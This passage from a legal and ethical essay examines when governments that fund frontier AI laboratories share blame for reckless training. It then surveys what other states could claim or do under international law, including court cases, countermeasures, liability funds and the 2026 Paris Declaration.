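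But the risk may not rise in proportion. Parfit added a version in which the cart is already full, so another pint spills over the side. A laboratory that already has more money than it can use is in a similar position. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so another $100 million might not have changed what it trained. In 1984 Parfit thought that someone could still act wrongly in such a case by belonging to a group that together does harm. By 1988 he had changed his mind and thought that the effects of single acts were enough to explain what was wrong. Either way, the excuse requires that the company have more money than it can use, and a government signing a contract with a young company can't know that it will.

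### When is a funder complicit?

We can also judge a small contribution as a form of complicity, which depends partly on what the contributor knew and wanted. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, base a helper's blame on four things: how bad the main wrong was, how responsible the helper was for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

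No one can be complicit unless the laboratory does something wrong. If the laboratory takes every reasonable precaution and has a good enough reason for the remaining risk, it wrongs nobody, and neither do its customers. Otherwise, its work is reckless, and doing it is wrong even if no disaster follows.

Lepora and Goodin measure the *centrality* of a contribution to a wrong by how many of the possible ways of bringing about the wrong would have required that contribution. The Pentagon's money was probably necessary in very few of the ways Anthropic could have trained its recent models. A state's contribution would be far more central if it lent a laboratory the only computer large enough for the training, because almost every way of training the models would require that computer.

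A contributor also has to know about the wrong and that its own act contributes to it, though Lepora and Goodin do not require a shared purpose. Knowing that a technology is dangerous is different from knowing that a particular company is handling it recklessly. A customer could learn of the danger from the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A failed safety test that the company ignored would be much better evidence of recklessness. As under the no-harm rule, choosing not to ask for the test results is no excuse.

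No government wants a catastrophe, but one that shares the purpose of the reckless work it funds is more blameworthy for helping. A ministry shares that purpose if it presses for a release before the tests are finished, but not if it pays for more tests. A government that works more closely with a laboratory may be more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017) treats people who commit a wrong jointly as principals who each bear full responsibility. A government that plans a reckless training run with a laboratory can't reduce its responsibility by pointing to its share of the funding.

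Complicity can still be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve some greater good, according to the publisher's description of Lepora and Goodin's book. An example from Lepora's field is aid workers who have to deal with a militia to reach its victims. A government might likewise keep its contract with a careless laboratory because that is the only way to get independent testers inside. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, is stricter and considers an accomplice's contributing act always blameworthy. Even on the more lenient view, the government would have to use the contract to get testers inside, and leave if that failed.

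### Can a contract matter more than its price?

A government order can help a company raise private money. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine if regulators authorised it. Pfizer did not need the money for its research, but it knew it would have a buyer. A laboratory could use a similar promise to raise money from a bank or an investor. A defence contract may also reassure private customers, because it can involve long vetting. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance.

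Anthropic has acted as if government business were worth more than the payments. In 2025 it offered its model to federal agencies for $1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* suggested that the rewards of working with government included steady contracts, priority access to chips and influence over standards. This is a journalist's interpretation, and the $1 offer may simply have been meant to win customers who would pay later, a common practice among software companies.

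The Pentagon's later blacklisting of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and some investors raised similar concerns, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

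Those effects came from a public attack on the company and a ban on defence contractors dealing with it. They show that a government can frighten customers away, but not that the original contract had attracted them. One investor told Fortune (2026) that the loss was "really just one contract", and another thought the publicity would help the company. In May, three months after the blacklisting, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. State-owned investors from Singapore took part. A judge had suspended the contested measures in March, so the fundraising doesn't fully show what effect they would have had, but it does suggest that by 2026 the company could attract investors without the Pentagon's approval.

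Nobody seems to have published good evidence on whether the contract attracted investors in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. Loan agreements or investors' internal papers that mentioned the contract would help settle the question.

### Which facts decide?

Most of the relevant facts are about what would have happened without the state's money:

| Defence | Facts that help it succeed | Facts that make it fail |
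|---|---|---|
| Foreigners benefit | The people at risk have guaranteed access to something that prevents serious harm to them, and no safer project would provide it | The host state can cut off access, or nobody asked governments that could have answered |
| Restraint changes nothing | Another developer would build an equally dangerous model just as soon | The rival depends on the state's chips or research, or would stop under an agreement |
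| Leading lowers the risk | Independent tests show that the state's laboratory is safer, and the rival slows down or gives up | Both go ahead and the rival hurries |
| The share is small | The laboratory already had enough money, and the state had no sign of recklessness | The state paid early, its promise brought in other investors, or it kept paying after bad test results |

A government can't easily use all three defences for the same payment. If its money was too little to affect the risk, it was probably also too little to speed up a malaria cure or keep a rival behind. If the money did achieve those things, the government has to accept that it may also have increased the risk.

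## What could other countries claim or do if the duty is breached?

If a state breaches its duty to prevent harm from AI, other countries can demand that it stop the breach, guarantee that it will not happen again and repair any damage. These are the ordinary consequences of an internationally wrongful act, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in its climate opinion that they follow from a breach of the duty to prevent environmental harm. Getting a court to order any of them against the leading AI states is much harder.

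### Stopping, promising and repairing

Suppose a host state does nothing after a laboratory's model fails a safety test, and months later the model shuts down hospitals in Nairobi. The state breached its duty by failing to supervise the laboratory. To end the breach, it would have to start supervising, for instance by ordering the laboratory to suspend training until it has repaired its security, but it would not have to ban AI. If a foreign government breached the duty by paying the laboratory an instalment after reading the test results, it would have to withhold the next one.

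Kenya could demand that the state stop the breach before anything happened to Kenya's hospitals. The law firm Aceris Law writes in a Mondaq summary of the climate opinion that the duties to stop a breach and guarantee against repetition apply "regardless of whether harm is established". A state also can't pay for the damage and continue the breach, because its original duty remains in force.

A guarantee that a breach will not happen again can require practical measures as well as a promise. In 1999 Arizona executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom officials had not told of their right to contact the German consulate. Germany asked for an assurance that this would not happen again, and in 2001 the International Court of Justice ruled that an American programme to train officials was enough. The equivalent for AI might be a licensing law or a programme of inspections.

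*Reparation* takes three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, for example by returning stolen data. Compensation covers losses measurable in money, and satisfaction is a formal acknowledgement or apology. The Court's awards can be small. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million after Nicaragua dug channels in a wetland disputed between them. In 2018 the Court awarded Costa Rica $378,890.59, including $120,000 for the environmental damage itself. Most of the rest was for expenses.

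### Proving what caused the harm

Compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the harm. According to SDG News' *UN's Top Court Warns States Face Legal Consequences for Climate Harm*, the Court still thought it possible to attribute climate damage to particular states, even in complex cases where many states have contributed to cumulative harm.

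Kenya would have to trace the hospital shutdown to the model and show that proper supervision would have prevented it. Bosnia's claim for compensation failed on the second step. If the claim were against a foreign funder, Kenya would probably also have to show that the laboratory would have acted differently without the money, which is hard if the laboratory already had billions in the bank.

The Court has been more flexible about proof after a war. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm from the conflict of 1998 to 2003, though Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Many records were missing, so the Court estimated total sums for broad kinds of damage. In Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, Uganda had to prove that its failures had not caused a particular injury. Kenya could ask the Court to shift the burden of proof in a similar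 way if the host state controlled all the laboratory's records. But the Court relied on Uganda's position as an occupying power, and few governments have that much control over a laboratory.

### Who may complain?

Kenya could bring a claim because its own hospitals were damaged. If the duty to prevent harm from AI were owed to all states, like the climate duty in the Court's 2025 opinion, Chile could demand that the host state start supervising its laboratories even if no Chilean hospital was damaged. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, Chile could also claim reparation on behalf of the victims, but not for itself.

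A state that was not injured by the breach might be able to sue. This could help if, for example, Kenya was injured but its government did not want to offend a country that was about to build a data centre there. The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya is a precedent. In 2022 the International Court of Justice accepted that The Gambia could sue under the Genocide Convention although it had suffered no injury.

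It is uncertain whether the duty would be owed to all states in the case of AI. The host state could argue that the climate is a common concern of humanity, while a power cut in Kenya is a matter between two governments, as the smoke from the Trail smelter was. That argument is less plausible for an engineered pathogen or a system beyond human control. But it matters less whether the duty is owed to all states in those cases, because almost every state could claim to be at risk itself.

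### No case without consent

A state with a valid complaint may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in advance, in a treaty or for that one case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was in progress, and has not renewed it. The People's Republic of China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have never given a general acceptance. The United Kingdom has, but it excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so neither Kenya nor Australia could rely on it. The disputes over the *Alabama* and the Trail smelter reached arbitrators because both sides agreed to arbitration.

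Kenya might therefore prefer to sue a foreign funder that does accept the Court's jurisdiction. It would then face another rule, from a 1954 case in which the Court refused to decide whether an absent state had broken the law. The case concerned gold that German forces had taken from Rome. The gold had belonged to Albania's national bank, and Italy claimed it as compensation for a wrong it said Albania had committed, but Albania was not a party to the case.

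The same rule applies to obligations owed to all. In 1995 the Court dismissed Portugal's case against Australia, which had made a treaty with Indonesia about the oil off East Timor. The Court could not judge Australia without first judging Indonesia's occupation of the territory, and Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

If the host state did not take part in the case, a claim that the funder assisted its breach would probably fail for this reason. Kenya would have to argue instead that the funder had breached a duty of its own. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for administering the island. But this argument requires a foreign funder to have its own duty of prevention, and whether it does is one of the least settled points in the law.

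### The Marshall Islands' nuclear cases

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands. In April 2014 the islands' government took nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Six of them, including the United States and China, had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only the cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom went ahead.

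In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without considering disarmament. It found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, because the country had not first made its specific complaint clear to each government. At a conference in Mexico two months before filing, the country had accused nuclear states in general of failing in their duty, but the majority did not think that was enough. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

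A country with a complaint about AI can avoid that mistake by writing to the government concerned before suing, identifying the conduct and the rule at issue, and asking for an answer. It can do less to stop a government that expects a claim from narrowing its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The United Kingdom narrowed its own in 2017, when it excluded claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented.

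A country that wins its case may still receive no compensation. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

An injured country could also sue the company. After the Bhopal disaster, India sued Union Carbide in New York. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India's courts, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. Such a case doesn't need the host state's consent, but the court decides only what the company owes.

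### Asking for an advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the host states' consent. The climate request began with Pacific students who lobbied their governments, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Island states led by Vanuatu then took the idea to the Assembly. As of mid-November 2026, no UN body appears to have made such a request about AI.

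A majority of the UN General Assembly might agree to ask judges whether the leading AI states are breaking the law. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China and American allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel. But voting for a scientific study is easier than putting that question to judges, and China might hesitate because the answer would apply to it too.

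The wording of the request would matter. In its climate request, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice separately about the consequences for states "particularly vulnerable" to climate change and for present and future generations. For AI, it could ask separately about host states and funding states, and about countries with fragile hospitals and power grids. A request from the Assembly would also be safer than one from a specialised agency. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because the legality of using them was outside that agency's work.

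The aftermath of the climate opinion suggests how much other countries could expect. allAfrica (2026) reported that the Assembly endorsed the opinion in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those that voted against it. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports that one delegate said the Court's broad rule would interfere with each state's right to manage its energy policy. The resolution is not binding, and Lotte Leicht of Climate Rights International (2026) complained that major emitters were still resisting any process that would advance compensation.

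An opinion on AI could still change how governments argue, and a claimant could cite it in later negotiations. But if the Court held that the no-harm rule does not extend to AI, or declined to answer, worried countries would be in a weaker position than before.

### Countermeasures

An injured state can respond without going to court by suspending an obligation it owes to the state in breach. Lawyers call this a *countermeasure*. In 1978, when France would not let Pan Am change to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris, the United States prepared to ban some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal did not consider the response clearly disproportionate.

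The Articles on State Responsibility set strict limits on countermeasures. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, which rules out bombing a data centre. The response must also be proportionate. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the water from their shared stretch of the Danube, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate.

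The unsettled law makes countermeasures especially risky in a dispute about AI. If Kenya suspended part of a trade treaty and a tribunal later found that the no-harm rule did not cover AI, Kenya would be the one in breach. Kenya acting alone would also have little effect on a large economy. Other states might join in if the duty were owed to all, but the Articles leave open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures.

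A state can take unfriendly but lawful measures even if no duty has been breached. It can refuse to buy a laboratory's models, or its sovereign fund can decline to invest again. Countries that supply chips or the machines that make them have more leverage, although trade law may limit what they can withhold. Some of them have instead moved toward cooperation with the United States. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in November that nine countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains. The declaration calls for coordinated action against supply chain disruptions, so a signatory would find it hard to justify cutting off an American laboratory.

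Most disputes about cross-border harm end in negotiation, but governments have so far set up few ways to negotiate over harm from AI. In September, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA. The system is meant to keep an incident from becoming a security crisis between the two powers. That would benefit other countries too, but it would not settle what either power owed a third country, such as Kenya.

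### Paying without having done wrong

All these claims depend on a breach, so a state that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even if a model built on its territory caused deaths abroad. Some treaties instead require compensation whether or not anyone was careless.

The space liability treaty makes the launching state itself liable for damage on the Earth's surface. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris, and claimed just over C$6 million, the costs it would not otherwise have incurred. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

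When a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. Nobody is known to have died, and everyone knew whose satellite it was, but Canada still recovered only half its claim, three years after the crash. Under the space Liability Convention, states negotiate first and can then ask for a claims commission, whose decision is binding only if they have agreed to that. A country harmed by an AI model might have to bargain in the same way.

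The main nuclear treaties make the operator liable and require it to have insurance. According to Tran, the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, provides three layers of money. The operator must have cover of at least €700 million, the state where the plant stands adds €500 million, and the member states together provide another €300 million. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the operator paid out more than 10 trillion yen (about €60 billion), mostly with money advanced by the Japanese government. Japan is outside the Paris Convention, but that is about 40 times the €1.5 billion the three layers provide.

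A liability cap can also encourage the dangerous activity. Tran recounts that American companies were reluctant to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 backed a limited amount of private insurance with a federal guarantee. A government that offered AI laboratories a similar guarantee would be both compensating victims and subsidising development, and would become a funding state if it was not one already.

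The International Law Commission considered a more general rule. Julio Barbosa, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, first wanted states to be strictly liable for cross-border harm, according to Pemmaraju. Other members objected that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that a state should be liable only for a lack of due diligence, and that the operator should pay for the damage even if nobody had done anything wrong.

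In 2006 the Commission completed principles on allocating the loss. Under these, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to hold insurance or other financial security. If that is not enough, the state of origin should ensure that more money is available. The operator is whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens, so for AI this could be the laboratory or a customer running the model. The principles are not binding, and they do not require a foreign investor to pay. They were also written for the same activities as the 2001 articles on prevention, so the same argument about physical consequences would arise.

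### A fund for AI accidents

Tran examines how these schemes might work for AI, along with the programmes that compensated people injured by Covid vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Those programmes reached people in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. A similar programme would suit the families in Nairobi, who could not easily prove what had gone wrong inside a foreign laboratory. Tran expects that effective rules will need several layers, including strict liability, pooled funds and some sharing of risk between states, but does not propose a particular institution.

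It also sets out the objections. A reactor has one obvious operator, but a small company in a poor country might adapt a foreign model and be unable to pay when it fails. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI accident. If states underwrite a fund, taxpayers could bear the losses while companies keep the profits, and companies might take less care as a result.

The last objection is weaker when the government was part of the project. Tran notes that few scholars want states to fully underwrite such schemes, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or directly benefit from it. A state that commissions a model or owns a large share of the laboratory fits that exception. A treaty could therefore base each state's contribution partly on how much it spends on frontier AI. Similarly, states with more reactor capacity already pay more into the last layer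 of the European nuclear scheme. Under such a treaty, Kenya would not have to prove that any one funding payment had caused the accident.

### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. In it, policymakers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They add that this should protect those affected, "including where harm crosses borders".

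The sentence is weaker than some reports made it sound. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that policymakers had committed themselves to clarifying responsibility, but the declaration does not use "commit" in this sentence, though it does elsewhere. It also gives a second reason for the clarification, to provide AI companies with legal certainty. Either a law that capped what companies owed or one that made them pay in full would provide that certainty. The sentence does not mention what states themselves owe or the consequences of funding a laboratory.

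The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The two counts were probably made at different times, since Canada announced that the declaration was open to new signatories and that the list would change, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed.

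The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but his government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked any means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. For Kenya, the absence of the two main host states matters most. But France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not joined the Call for Control in September, so the number of governments willing to sign such a declaration is growing.

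### When compensation comes too late

Bigger compensation funds would help after a blackout or a limited epidemic, but no fund could compensate for the worst AI catastrophes. If one killed 80 million people, Anthropic's estimated $131 billion on hand would come to about $1,600 per death, and the three layers of the European nuclear scheme to less than €20. If everyone died, no one would be left to bring a claim or hear it.

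This also weakens liability as a deterrent. A company can't lose more than it owns, so damages of $10 trillion deter it no more than damages that would just bankrupt it. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked harm it could never pay for. The company would then pay for some of the risk of catastrophe while it still existed. Compulsory insurance could work before any accident, because an insurer can inspect a laboratory and refuse to cover a dangerous training run. But insurers need risks they can estimate, and Tran finds that private insurance works best where the possible harm has clear limits.

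The most valuable remedies for the states at risk don't depend on damage, especially an order to stop a breach and a guarantee against repetition. The International Court of Justice can also order *provisional measures* while a case is pending, if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked for such measures against France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. The Court told France to avoid tests that caused radioactive fallout on the two countries' territory, but France carried on testing.

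The following year, though, French leaders announced publicly that the atmospheric tests would end. The Court held that these statements were legally binding even without a treaty, because France had intended to be bound by them, and closed the case. A funding state could likewise declare that it would not pay for the training of a frontier model until independent testers had examined the laboratory's safeguards, and that it would stop paying if the laboratory ignored their findings. Other countries could ask for such a declaration now, without proving a breach or waiting for an accident. If the state clearly intended to be bound, breaking the promise would itself breach international law.
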